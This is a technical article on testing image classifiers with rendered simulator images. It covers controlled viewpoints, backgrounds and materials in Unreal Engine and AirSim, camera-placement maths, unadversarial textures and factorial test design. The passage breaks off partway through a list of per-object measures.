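# Rendered datasets for testing classifier robustness: controlling viewpoint, background and object class in simulator images

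## Why test an image classifier on rendered pictures?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers mostly use a subset with 1,000 labels and about 1.4 million images. Many of the labels are narrow, such as the separate ones for folding chairs and barber chairs. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer is correct. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would score 0.1%.

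A rendered image is a picture that a computer calculates from a 3D description of a scene. Researchers often make these images with a game engine, such as Unreal Engine, which is software that draws 3D scenes for games and that other programs can control. They test classifiers on rendered images because photographs, though realistic, are poor evidence about why a classifier fails.

Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph of a mug lying on its side in a dark kitchen. The cause could be the angle, the light, the kitchen or a combination of them. If the classifier correctly labels a second photograph, of an upright mug in a sunny garden, we learn little about the cause because all three have changed. Standing the first mug up in the same kitchen and photographing it again would test the effect of the angle, but only for that mug. ObjectNet applies a similar idea on a large scale, using photographs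 that people staged with random rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints, but several things still change from one picture to the next.

The angle, the light and the kitchen are nuisance factors, which are properties of the image that should not change the correct label. A classifier is invariant to a factor if its output stays the same when the factor changes. Failures of invariance tend to show up under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. In the kind of shift that matters here, the distribution P(X) of pictures X changes, so that sideways mugs become more common, but the distribution P(Y | X) of the label Y given the picture stays the same, because a sideways mug is still a mug.

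### Cows on grass

In statistics, two properties are confounded when they vary together, so that we cannot separate their effects using the data. In an invented example, a test set holds 200 photographs of cows and camels, a pair that *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) also uses. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. One classifier responds only to the ground, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another responds to the animal and is right nine times in ten, whatever the ground.

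| Scene | Photographs | Correct, ground-based classifier | Correct, animal-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Cow on sand | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Camel on grass | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Camel on sand | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

The scores are identical, although one of the classifiers ignores the animal. With 50 pictures in each row, the ground-based classifier drops to 50%, the same as random guessing, while the animal-based one stays at 90%.

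Keeping the photographs and looking only at the two middle rows is a sensible first step if somebody has recorded what the animals are standing on. But ten pictures are not many, and real cows on sand probably differ from real cows on grass in other ways. They may be further from the camera, or knee-deep in water. Splitting the photographs again for each of these differences soon leaves some rows empty.

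Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a recognition system's output for three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, it returned water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another seaside scene, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are too few to measure the problem, and the comparison is confounded because the change from pasture to beach also added waves and a boat.

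The opposite error also happens. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) cites a network that described a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper calls a rule like "green hills mean sheep" a shortcut, because it does well on the training data for a reason nobody intended. It adds that many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly grazing on grass. If so, collecting more photographs in the same way will mostly add more cows on grass.

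### What rendering offers, and its price

In a rendered scene, a cow and the ground beneath it are separate 3D objects, so a program can replace the grass with sand without moving the cow or the camera. In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine to place 70 animal models in 64 backgrounds. They reason that if a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the failure. This holds provided that the change of scene doesn't also change the lighting. Photograph collections that sort objects by their surroundings don't support the same inference, because each picture has a different animal as well as a different background.

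Rendered pictures don't need to be labelled by hand, because the program that renders them also places the object in the scene. The program can also record the camera position, the material and the colour of the light for every picture. Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, also had the program save a mask with each image that marks which pixels belong to the object.

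Rare scenes take no longer to render than common ones. An elephant in a museum takes about as long as an elephant on a savanna, which for Bordes and colleagues was around one second on one graphics card. They rendered all 215,040 animal pictures in about an hour on 64 cards. Being able to render rare scenes this easily is a large part of the appeal for driving research, where the most important scenes are ones nobody wants to stage.

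The drawback is that rendered pictures are not photographs, which makes a low score on them hard to interpret. The strongest model in Leinberger's comparison scored 81.1% on ImageNet photographs and 38.6% on the thesis's main rendered set. Some of that drop is deliberate, because the renderings include views from above, glass objects and scenes in red light. Some may come from the 3D models or the artificial look of the images, but the two scores alone don't show how much. *Synscapes* (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018), which presents a rendered set of street scenes, describes the same difficulty for driving. When a system misses a simulated pedestrian, it may have a real flaw, or it may be reacting to the simulation and would have handled the identical real street correctly.

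Renderings look artificial, which can affect a classifier's score, so they are usually compared with other renderings. Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, a bachelor's thesis at Bamberg, rendered 86,016 images of seven kinds of object in every combination of the chosen settings. The best network scored 37.5% on the full set and 70.5% on the 224 images with a front view, the original material, white light and no fog. Both figures come from the same engine and 3D models, so the artificial look can't easily explain the 33-point difference.

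I find this argument mostly convincing, but the subtraction cancels the effect of the artificial look only if that look lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both sets of pictures. A network that already has trouble recognizing a cup that looks slightly plastic might lose more accuracy under red light than it would with a real cup. This is one form of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference in a model's behaviour between rendered images and photographs of comparable scenes.

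### The models, and how to get a label out of them

A handful of model families recur in the experiments:

- **ResNet** is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, layer after layer, with extra connections that skip layers and make very deep versions trainable. ResNet-50, with 50 layers, is the usual older baseline.
- **Vision transformer (ViT)** cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and relates every patch to every other from the first layer on.
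- **CLIP**, from OpenAI, learns from web images and the text that goes with them, so that a picture and a fitting description end up with similar numerical codes.
- **DINOv2**, from Meta, learns from images without labels: a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's own.
- **DINOv3**, which Siméoni and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, introduced, scales up the same approach. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound images, it trained on 1.689 billion Instagram pictures, and Meta condensed the original model of 7 billion parameters into a family of smaller ones.

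ResNet and vision transformer are network architectures, while CLIP and DINO are training methods. The CLIP and DINO models in these tests are mostly vision transformers.

CLIP and the DINO models turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers *z*. They don't produce an ImageNet label by themselves, so Leinberger uses three methods to turn *z* into a label.

A built-in classification head is a final layer, already trained on ImageNet, that gives each label *i* a score ℓᵢ. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

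The nearest-neighbour method needs no further training. It compares *z* with the stored embeddings of labelled ImageNet photographs and takes a vote among the labels of the *k* most similar ones. Each vote has weight exp(s/τ), where *s* is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, used as a measure of their similarity, and τ is a constant. A smaller τ gives the closest neighbours a larger share of the vote.

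For a linear probe, the researcher leaves the network as it is and trains a single layer on top of it, ℓ = Wz + b, with one row of the matrix *W* for each of the 1,000 labels. If a probe does well, the information about the class was already in the embedding, in a form that simple weighted sums can pick out. (CLIP has a route of its own as well: compare the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a mug" and take the closest.)

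All three methods use photographs to link embeddings to labels, so rendered pictures are new to them. The choice of method still affects the result. In Leinberger's tests, the large DINOv2 model scored 85.9% on ImageNet photographs with a classification head and 81.1% with nearest neighbours. On the renderings, it scored 37.6% and 38.6%. The one-point difference is too small to show that nearest neighbours works better on renderings, but the head's clear advantage on photographs disappeared. Comparing one model's score with a classification head to another's with nearest neighbours could therefore mislead.

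### From turntables to game engines

Researchers were controlling how objects appeared in pictures before they used game engines. Nene, Nayar and Murase described Columbia University's COIL-100 collection in a technical report that the university dates to February 1996. They put 100 objects on a motorised turntable in front of a black background and photographed each one every 5 degrees, which gives 72 views per object and 7,200 pictures. The collection varies little besides the viewing angle. It is now available through TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets.

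LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, built a much more ambitious version, the NORB dataset. They bought 50 toys in five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars) and painted them all the same bright green so that the category could not be identified by colour or surface. A computer controlled the turntable, the camera arm and the lamps. With 36 azimuths (directions around the toy), 9 elevations (heights of the camera above the horizontal), 6 lighting conditions and two cameras, the 50 toys produced 194,400 images. They then cut out the toys with their shadows, scaled them to a common size, since most airplanes were bigger than most human figures, and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

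This let them test one kind of network on harder scenes. On toys it had not trained on, a convolutional network made 7.1% errors against plain backgrounds, 10.6% against textured ones and 16.7% in clutter with a second toy nearby. They retrained it for each condition, and the two harder tests added a "no object" category, so these figures do not measure the effect of the background alone. The design still resembles that of later rendered tests. LeCun and colleagues expected practical systems to need natural images for training, and valued NORB for fair comparisons and for measuring invariance.

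With rendering, researchers no longer had to paint objects or put them on a turntable. ShapeNet (2015) collected 3D models by category, and CLEVR (2017) offered scenes of simple geometric solids. Bordes and colleagues say such datasets offer good control but lack realism. Meanwhile, driving researchers had turned to games. Wrenninge and Unger describe Virtual KITTI, which copied the layout of real filmed streets; Synthia, which used the Unity engine; and a set of images taken from *Grand Theft Auto V*. Simulators such as AirSim, which Microsoft built on Unreal Engine for drones and cars, date from the same period. In 2021, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues released *3DB*, a general library for finding the weaknesses of vision models in simulation. In 2023, PUG used Unreal Engine to render 88,328 pictures covering 151 of the ImageNet classes. The two Bamberg theses build directly on PUG.

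### Testing is not training

Rendered images can be used to test a classifier or to train one, and these uses are easy to confuse. In a robustness test, researchers take a model trained on photographs and use renderings only to evaluate it, leaving its image network unchanged. Researchers also train models on renderings, usually because labelled photographs are expensive, and then apply those models to real photographs.

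Wrenninge and Unger trained DeepLab, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, on photographs and tested it on renderings, then did the reverse. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. After training on photographs, DeepLab scored 78.8 on photographs and 63.6 on the Synscapes renderings. After training on Synscapes, it scored 50.4 on photographs, compared with 76.6 for the same set-up trained on photographs.

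Unrealistic images make test measurements less accurate, though a good baseline can partly correct for this. When they are used for training, their flaws affect the classifier itself. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning, 2025) studies the common remedy of mixing real and synthetic images in the training set. Some datasets can be used for both training and testing. For example, *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) has 105,500 synthetic images of 211 classes of German traffic sign, which can train a recogniser or show how sensitive an existing one is to a change in a single scene parameter.

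## How does a simulator such as AirSim produce a labelled test image?

Microsoft Research built AirSim so that people could develop software for drones and cars without risking real vehicles. Much of it therefore has little to do with images. *AirSim* (Shah, Dey and colleagues, 2017) describes a physics engine that updates a vehicle's motion up to 1,000 times a second, and models of the vehicle's barometer, magnetometer and GPS receiver. Unreal Engine renders the images. AirSim is a plugin, or add-on, that works in any Unreal project, so it can use the hundreds of ready-made environments in Unreal's online marketplace, many of them reconstructed from photographs of real places.

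To test a classifier, a researcher needs only the small part of AirSim that lets a Python program arrange a scene, place the camera and save the picture. AirSim provides this through an API, a set of commands that other programs can call. The commands needed here all start with `sim`, a prefix that marks commands that only make sense in a simulation.

| Step | AirSim command | Condition |
|---|---|---|
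| Place and turn the object | `simSetObjectPose` | Unreal must list the object as "Movable" |
| Change its surface | `simSetObjectMaterial`, `simSetObjectMaterialFromTexture` | Needs an existing Unreal material or an image file |
| Add fog, dust, rain or snow | `simEnableWeather`, `simSetWeatherParameter` | Strength runs from 0 to 1 |
| Move the sun | `simSetTimeOfDay` | The scene needs Unreal's standard sky and a directional light |
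| Add and dim a lamp | `simSpawnObject`, `simSetLightIntensity` | Dimming works on lamps that the program has added |
| Move the camera | `simSetVehiclePose` | Simplest in "Computer Vision" mode |
| Take the picture and mask | `simGetImages` | One call can return both |

### From a downloaded model to a scene

The renderer starts with a mesh, which defines an object's shape, and a texture, which is a flat image it wraps around that shape. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) took a warplane from Sketchfab, a website for 3D models. They exported it in the common GLTF file format, imported it into Unreal and placed it in a simulated city.

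Scale is easy to get wrong at this stage. Unreal uses centimetres, while AirSim's commands use metres. AirSim converts positions automatically, but it doesn't detect a model imported at the wrong size, such as a warplane that is far too small. Measuring each model once in the editor would catch this error.

The program assigns the label, so the label is correct only if the program has placed the object. Unreal generates new names for the objects in a scene on each run, so a program that searches for a name from an earlier run may find nothing. AirSim then returns a position of "not a number" values. A program that does not check for these values can save hundreds of pictures of an empty street labelled "warplane". The documentation recommends giving the object a fixed name or tag in the editor. Each tag should be unique because AirSim uses the first match.

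A fog setting of 0.5 in AirSim is half the maximum and doesn't correspond to a stated visibility in metres. Fog also hides distant objects more than near ones, so the same setting makes an object harder to classify at 40 metres than at 10.

The sun in AirSim stays fixed by default. Once a program turns on the time-of-day feature, the sun moves at its natural speed, and AirSim updates its position every 60 seconds. A run of 5,000 pictures at one second each lasts 83 minutes, during which the sun moves about 20 degrees. If the program renders all the front views first and all the top views last, the light will differ between them. Resetting the time before each picture avoids this.

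### Pointing the camera

In Computer Vision mode, AirSim simulates no physics and shows no vehicle, and a program can put the cameras anywhere. According to *Image APIs*, a page of AirSim's documentation, the program does this by moving an invisible vehicle to which the cameras are attached.

Suppose that the centre of the object is at (x₀, y₀, z₀). The camera should stand at distance *r* from it, at azimuth θ (the compass direction from the object to the camera, measured from north towards east) and elevation φ (the angle above the horizontal). The horizontal part of the distance is r·cos φ, which splits into a northward and an eastward part. The vertical part is r·sin φ. AirSim's x axis points north, its y axis east and its z axis down, so a higher camera has a smaller z:

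x = x₀ + r·cos φ·cos θ

y = y₀ + r·cos φ·sin θ

z = z₀ − r·sin φ

To look back at the object, the camera has to face the opposite compass direction and tilt down by the elevation angle:

yaw = θ + 180°, pitch = −φ, roll = 0

A camera with yaw ψ and pitch *p* looks along (cos p·cos ψ, cos p·sin ψ, −sin p). Substituting the two angles gives (−cos φ·cos θ, −cos φ·sin θ, sin φ), which is the direction from the camera to the object, as required.

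For example, suppose the ground is at z = 0 and the object's centre is 1 metre above it, so z₀ = −1. If r = 10 m, θ = 90° and φ = 30°, the camera is 8.66 metres east of the object at z = −6, which is 6 metres above the ground. It faces west and tilts down by 30 degrees. A programmer who forgets that z points down and adds the camera's 5-metre height above the object's centre to z₀ will put the camera 4 metres underground.

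At φ = 90°, the camera is directly above the object whatever the azimuth θ. Changing θ then only rotates the image, so eight "top views" at eight azimuths are the same view at eight rotations.

Moving the camera around an object changes the background behind it as well as the viewpoint, unless the background is plain. Turning the object in front of a fixed camera keeps the background the same but changes which sides of the object are lit, unless the light is even.

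#### How large the object appears

At distance *r*, a camera with field of view α covers a strip 2r·tan(α/2) metres across. An object of height *h* near the middle of the picture therefore fills this fraction of the frame:

f = h / (2r·tan(α/2))

With h = 2 m, r = 10 m and α = 90°, the tangent is 1 and the fraction is 2/20, or 10%. Many classifiers use input images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the object is about 22 pixels high. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, it spans less than one and a half patches vertically.

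AirSim's default field of view is a wide 90 degrees, and its default image is 256 by 144 pixels. Unreal measures the angle across the width, so the formula applies directly only to square images. Square images also don't need to be cropped or squashed before they go to the classifier.

A careless camera path can change the viewpoint and the object's apparent size together. Suppose a camera flies in a straight line 5 metres above the object's centre, starting 20 metres away horizontally and ending directly overhead. The elevation angle rises from 14 to 90 degrees while the distance shrinks from 20.6 to 5 metres, so by the formula the object appears about four times as large. If the classifier does better on the later pictures, the cause could be the view from above or the extra pixels.

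Keeping *r* constant removes most of this, though not for long, thin objects. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 2.5 times as much of the picture's width from the side as from the front. A researcher can accept this difference and measure what happens when a real camera circles a car. Alternatively, adjusting *r* so that the car always covers the same number of pixels comes closer to measuring the effect of the angle alone.

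### Taking the picture and its mask

The following lines place the camera and take two images. The angles are in radians, and `x0`, `y0` and `z0` are the coordinates of the object's centre.

```python
x = x0 + r * cos(phi) * cos(theta)
y = y0 + r * cos(phi) * sin(theta)
z = z0 - r * sin(phi)
pose = airsim.Pose(airsim.Vector3r(x, y, z),
                   airsim.to_quaternion(-phi, 0, theta + pi))
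client.simSetVehiclePose(pose, True)
time.sleep(0.1)
picture, mask = client.simGetImages([
    airsim.ImageRequest("0", airsim.ImageType.Scene, False, False),
    airsim.ImageRequest("0", airsim.ImageType.Segmentation, False, False)])
```

The "Scene" image is the ordinary picture. In the "Segmentation" image, every mesh has a flat colour that stands for a number from 0 to 255. The pixels with the object's colour form its mask.

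The default numbers are unreliable for this purpose. At the start of a run, AirSim numbers each mesh by adding up the character codes of the letters in its name and taking the remainder after dividing by 255. It ignores digits, so "Cup_1" and "Cup_2" get the same number, and unrelated names can too. Setting every mesh to 0 with one command and then giving the test object its own number fixes this. Requesting the mask uncompressed, as above, keeps its colours exact.

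Counting a mask's pixels gives the object's actual size in the picture, which is a check on the formula. An empty mask means that a building blocks the object or the camera missed it, and a mask that touches the edge of the frame means that part of the object may be cut off. A mask can't show whether thick fog has hidden the object, so someone should look at a sample of the foggiest pictures to see whether a person could still name the object.

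The program should then save the settings with the two images: the model, its position and rotation, the material, the weather values, the time of day and the camera. AirSim returns the camera's position with each picture, and it is better to save both this and the requested position, since they can differ. AirSim's own recording function stores only the data listed in its settings file.

### A warplane in fog

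Salman and colleagues wanted to know whether they could make an object easier to recognise by changing its surface rather than the classifier. They had in mind cases such as a drone company painting its own landing pads.

Their method reverses a well-known attack. A classifier's loss, L, is a number that measures how far its output is from the correct label *y*. In an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture *x* that makes the loss as large as possible. Salman and colleagues look for the change that makes it as small as possible:

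δ = arg min L(θ; x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, which stay fixed. Because nobody controls every pixel that a camera records, they restricted the change to the object's texture, an image of 200 by 200 pixels that starts out as random noise. A program repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a random photograph from ImageNet as a background, and a random position and rotation for the warplane.
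2. Render the warplane with the current texture in Mitsuba, a separate rendering program, and paste it onto the photograph.
3. Give the result to a ResNet-50 classifier and calculate the loss for the label "warplane".
4. Work out how each pixel of the texture affects the loss, and change it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Step 4 approximates how a change in the texture would change the finished picture, because renderers don't usually provide this information. The program uses a map of which texture pixel lands on which picture pixel, and ignores shadows and lighting. The resulting textures look like multicoloured splashes of paint.

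For the test itself, the researchers moved the warplane to AirSim. They placed it at five random locations in the city and photographed each scene from a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of camera positions around the plane, with the camera always pointing at it. This gave 5,000 pictures for each texture in each kind of weather. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classified each picture as soon as AirSim had rendered it. The comparison was demanding for the texture because the classifier and renderer were different from those used to design it, and the fog and dust had not been part of the design process.

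Salman and colleagues published the AirSim accuracies as bar charts without printing the numbers, so only the direction of the results is clear. Microsoft's *Unadversarial examples*, a blog post from the same team, describes the charts. The warplane, bus and trailer truck with optimised textures each scored higher than their ordinary versions at every strength of fog and dust. The optimised container ship did slightly worse than the ordinary ship in light fog and dust, but better in worse weather. The paper's summary, that the optimised objects did consistently better, is therefore a little too strong. The summary also doesn't specify whether a picture counted as correct only when the classifier ranked the right label first, or whenever the label was in its top five.

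Visibility in the simulator was poor, so a brighter warplane might have been easier to recognise whatever its pattern. To check this, the team tried a white warplane. It did worse than the ordinary dark one, so brightness alone doesn't explain the gain.

The grid of camera positions would have been a poor choice for studying viewpoint. If it is evenly spaced and centred on the plane, the farthest camera is nine times as far away as the nearest, so the plane's apparent size varies along with the viewing angle. This does not harm the comparison of textures, because both planes are shown from the same camera positions. All 5,000 pictures show a single 3D model, so they are much better evidence about that model than about warplanes in general.

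The team did give figures for two related tests. In one, a simulated drone had to land on a pad using a network that estimated the pad's position. The team trained this network on AirSim images, which shows that a simulator can label images with positions as easily as with class names. In clear air, the drone always landed correctly on both an ordinary pad and an optimised one. In fog, it succeeded 60% of the time on the ordinary pad and 100% on the optimised one. In thicker fog, it failed on the ordinary pad but succeeded more than 70% of the time on the optimised one.

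The second test used real objects instead of simulated ones. The researchers printed optimised patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to the objects, and photographed each object from 18 camera positions with and without its patch.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

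With only 18 photographs, each one accounts for more than five percentage points, and the warplane's gain amounts to three photographs. Microsoft's post gives somewhat different figures, with 78% for the patched warplane and a rise from 46% to 96% for the car, but they also show gains. However, these were flat patches, not the full textures from the AirSim test, so they don't show that the simulator's results for textures apply to real objects.

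### When a picture doesn't match its record

A simulator can save a picture that doesn't match the settings stored with it, usually because something in the scene hasn't finished changing. The program above pauses for 0.1 seconds to prevent this. Bondi and Shah's sample script for AirSim, *capture ir segmentation*, pauses for the same time after moving the camera so that the new position takes effect before the capture. For 5,000 pictures, the pauses add up to about eight minutes.

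Textures can also load late. To save memory, Unreal first loads a blurred version of a surface and replaces it with a sharp one when the camera comes near. A camera that jumps across the city and takes a picture immediately may record the blurred version. The classifier then gets a blurrier picture at the first viewpoint of each new location, and the resulting error looks like an effect of viewpoint or background. Waiting a few more frames helps, as does loading all textures in full beforehand if the graphics card has enough memory.

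Unreal adjusts exposure automatically, brightening dark scenes and darkening bright ones. If a program replaces a dark road with snow, the engine may darken the whole picture, including the object in front, so a test meant to change only the background also changes how the object looks. Fixing the exposure for the whole run prevents this, but leaves some pictures too dark or too bright.

Position errors matter most when a researcher wants pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same street with and without fog. If a simulated drone flies the route twice, it won't pass through exactly the same points. In a 224-pixel-wide picture with a 90-degree field of view, a sideways error of 1 metre shifts an object that is 10 metres away by 11 pixels. A safer method is to use Computer Vision mode, stop at each position and take both pictures there. AirSim's `pause` command also lets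 a program halt the simulation while it works.

A quick test catches many of these faults. The program renders the same baseline scene at the start, middle and end of the run, then compares the copies. If the classifier's outputs for them differ, something besides the intended settings is changing, and the size of the difference roughly indicates how small an effect the run can detect.

### Other pipelines and their speed

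Other tools follow the same steps but divide the work differently. 3DB, a library by Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, renders with Blender, a free program for making 3D models and films. The user lists the 3D models, the environments and the properties to vary, and the library renders the scenes and passes the images to the classifier. Rendering and testing form one process, as in the warplane experiment. This suits a search for failures because earlier results can guide the choice of the next scene.

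For PUG, Bordes and colleagues used Python to control scenes in Unreal Engine and published the rendered images, so other people can test new classifiers on them without installing an engine. Gutbier's thesis took a similar approach with a plugin for Unreal Engine 5. A fixed set of images makes scores easy to compare, but users can't test viewpoints that its makers left out. AirSim can be used either to produce a fixed set or to render new images on demand. It has ready-made controls for weather, sun and camera, but much of the rest of the software concerns vehicles, which is a disadvantage for this work.

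PUG's animal pictures were rendered at 3,360 an hour per graphics card, or about one a second. Games draw dozens of frames per second on similar hardware, so most of the time probably goes on changing the scene, waiting for it to settle and saving the file. At PUG's rate, one card would take about 26 hours to render Gutbier's 86,016 pictures, and less than an hour and a half for the 5,000 pictures of one warplane in one kind of weather. Time becomes a limit mainly when a test combines many settings, because each new factor multiplies the number of pictures.

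### AirSim today

Microsoft published its last release of AirSim in July 2022. Many scripts and datasets still depend on the software, but it dates from the Unreal Engine 4 period, and its installation guide refers to Python 3.5 and Visual Studio 2019. Two successors are based on its design.

Cosys-AirSim comes from Cosys-Lab, a research group at the University of Antwerp. According to Cosys-Lab's *AirSim APIs*, it keeps commands from the original AirSim such as `simSetObjectPose`, so a script written for the original should need fewer changes. It also adds instance segmentation, which gives each object its own colour in the mask, so two cups no longer share a number.

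Project AirSim departs further from the original AirSim. Its *API Overview* describes the commands as still evolving and does not list strict compatibility with the old ones as a goal, although many of the concepts carry over. Masks still depend on numbers assigned to objects, but users have to turn on a particular Unreal rendering option to see those numbers in the editor.

Cosys-AirSim looks easier to switch to for an existing AirSim test. Changing simulators mid-study is risky with either, because a new engine version may draw the same fog or metal differently, and a classifier could respond to that difference. Salman and colleagues planned to release compiled copies of their AirSim code and environments, which would let other people render new images with the original software long after its developers stop updating it.

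## How should the factors be varied so that a failure can be traced to one of them?

A program can combine viewpoints, backgrounds, materials and lights in far more ways than anyone has time to render. Statisticians call the choice of combinations the test's design. Four designs are common: changing one factor at a time, rendering every combination (a full factorial design), drawing combinations at random, and searching for scenes that make the classifier fail. The values a factor takes, such as "front view" and "top view", are called its levels.

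The table compares five rendered datasets. The last column gives the number of images each 3D model would need if the dataset included every combination of its factor levels.

| Test set | Design | 3D models | Images per 3D model | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUG: Animals | Full factorial | 70 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Gutbier | Full factorial | 28 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| PUG: ImageNet | One factor at a time | 724 | 122 | about 9.1 million |
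| Leinberger, Multi-Factor | One factor at a time | about 160 | 21 | 2,160 |
| Leinberger, Multi-Color | Full factorial | about 160 | 45 | 45 |

### One factor at a time

Each image in this design differs from a baseline scene in one factor. The baseline in PUG: ImageNet is usually an object in its default position, size and texture on a salt flat, the plainest of the scenes. For each 3D model, the set has 64 backgrounds, 18 rotations of the object, 18 rotations of the camera, 6 sizes, 9 textures and 7 light colours. That makes 122 images per 3D model and 88,328 in all.

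Rendering every combination of factors in *PUG* would take 64 × 18 × 18 × 7 × 9 × 7, or about 9.1 million images per 3D model. This count uses the seven sizes mentioned in the main text, but the appendix lists six, which fits the paper's total and lowers the count to 7.8 million. At one image a second, a graphics card would need at least three months for each model.

The baseline in Leinberger's Multi-Factor set shows the object from the front, with its original material, in natural light, without fog and on a plain default map. The thesis adds four views (back, left, right and top), five materials, five backgrounds, five lights and one fog setting. Each level has 160 images, roughly one per 3D model. The renderer keeps every object within 60% of the frame's width and height, so large and small objects appear at similar sizes.

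The basic measure is accuracy at a level, the share of images at level *v* that the classifier labels correctly:

A(v) = correct images at level v / all images at level v

The drop from baseline is A(v₀) − A(v), where v₀ is the baseline level. It helps to report the relative drop too. A fall from 80% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 20% to 5%, but the first is a loss of a quarter of the correct answers and the second is a loss of three quarters.

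This design makes even a single failure easy to trace, for the same reason as with the elephant on the road and in the museum, but the comparison has to use the right baseline. PUG: ImageNet changes the light in an opera house, not on the salt flat. ResNet-50 scored 13.6% on the lighting images and 35.7% on the size images, but that gap combines the effects of light and scene. The set also includes images of the opera house in white light, and a fair test of coloured light would use those as the baseline.

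The overall score is hard to interpret because it depends on which levels are included. The large DINOv2 model's 38.6% on the Multi-Factor set is the plain average of its scores on the 21 settings. Without the four extra views and five extra materials, it would have been about 44%.

### When two changes act together

One-factor-at-a-time tests can't detect interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. These invented accuracies show the problem:

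| | Plain floor | Cluttered kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Side view | 80% | 70% |
| Top view | 60% | 20% |

With the side view on a plain floor as its baseline, a one-factor-at-a-time test would contain every cell except the last. It would show that clutter costs 10 points and the top view 20, which suggests 50% for the two together. The real figure is 20%. The interaction is the difference between the effect of clutter from above and its effect from the side:

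(20 − 60) − (70 − 80) = −30 points

The extra failures can't sensibly be attributed to one factor, because either going back to the side view or clearing the kitchen would fix many of them.

Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale used to measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose each change alone halves accuracy from 80% to 40%, and both together reduce it to 20%. In percentage points, the interaction is +20, because the second change lowers accuracy by 40 points alone but by only 20 after the first. In relative terms there is no interaction, since each change halves accuracy either way. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so two severe changes together will nearly always lower it by fewer points than the sum of their separate effects.

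Leclerc and colleagues found an interaction between zoom and scene when they tested a ResNet-18 classifier on images of a rendered orange. The classifier was generally very accurate when they zoomed in by a factor of two, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. A test of zoom in a single scene could easily have missed this.

A full factorial design contains every combination of factor levels. PUG: Animals combines 70 animals and 64 backgrounds with 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera directions, which gives 215,040 images. Gutbier's set has seven classes (dial phone, desk, cup, banana, hammer, umbrella and chest) with four 3D models each. It shows these 28 models in 8 scenes, with 6 materials, under 4 light colours, from 8 camera positions, and with and without fog, which gives 86,016 images. Varying one factor at a time over the same levels would need only 24 images per 3D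 model, or 672 in all.

Rendering every combination of factor levels also repeats each comparison at different settings of the other factors. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a chapter on experimental design, illustrates this with three factors at two levels each. The eight combinations form the corners of a cube, and each of its 12 edges joins two combinations that differ in one factor. Eight observations therefore give four comparisons for every factor. A one-factor-at-a-time test gives only one comparison per factor, and rendering its scenes again would reproduce the same images.

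Averages from a full factorial set can still hide interactions. In the invented table, the top view averages 40% and the side view 75%, a difference of 35 points. But the difference is 20 points on the plain floor and 50 in the kitchen.

Gutbier's results allow a rough check for interactions. The best network scored 37.5% overall. On average, it scored about 23.5 points higher on front views, 11.5 higher on original materials and 2.5 higher under white light, but about 1.5 lower on scenes without fog. If these effects added up, it would score 73.5% on images with all four properties. Its actual score was 70.5%, so any interactions roughly cancel out for these images, though they could still be large elsewhere in the set.

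Some combinations of factors have to be left out because it is no longer fair to expect a classifier to give the correct label. Gutbier dropped oranges, among other objects, because they became unrecognisable under some materials and lights. Even a person would find it hard to name an orange with a metal surface under blue light. Settings can also affect each other in the renderer. For example, the same fog setting barely veiled the object under some lighting and almost hid it under other lighting.

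#### Comparing like with like

Leinberger's Multi-Color set combines nine colours of plastic with five views, always against the default background. The thesis reports that the large DINOv2 model fell from 48.1% with original materials to about 31% with plastic, and attributes the drop to the missing texture.

The plastic score is an average over all five views, including the difficult top view. In the Multi-Factor set, the same network averaged 32.6% over those five views with original materials, so the 48.1% probably comes from the front view alone. If so, the plastic lowered the score by about two points, and most of the apparent loss came from the change of views. A full factorial set allows a fair comparison, but only if the analyst averages both scores over the same views.

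### Following each object across views

Accuracy at a level doesn't show whether a classifier keeps missing the same objects. Two other measures help:

- **Worst-view accuracy** is the lowest accuracy at any view, the minimum of A(v) over all views *v*.
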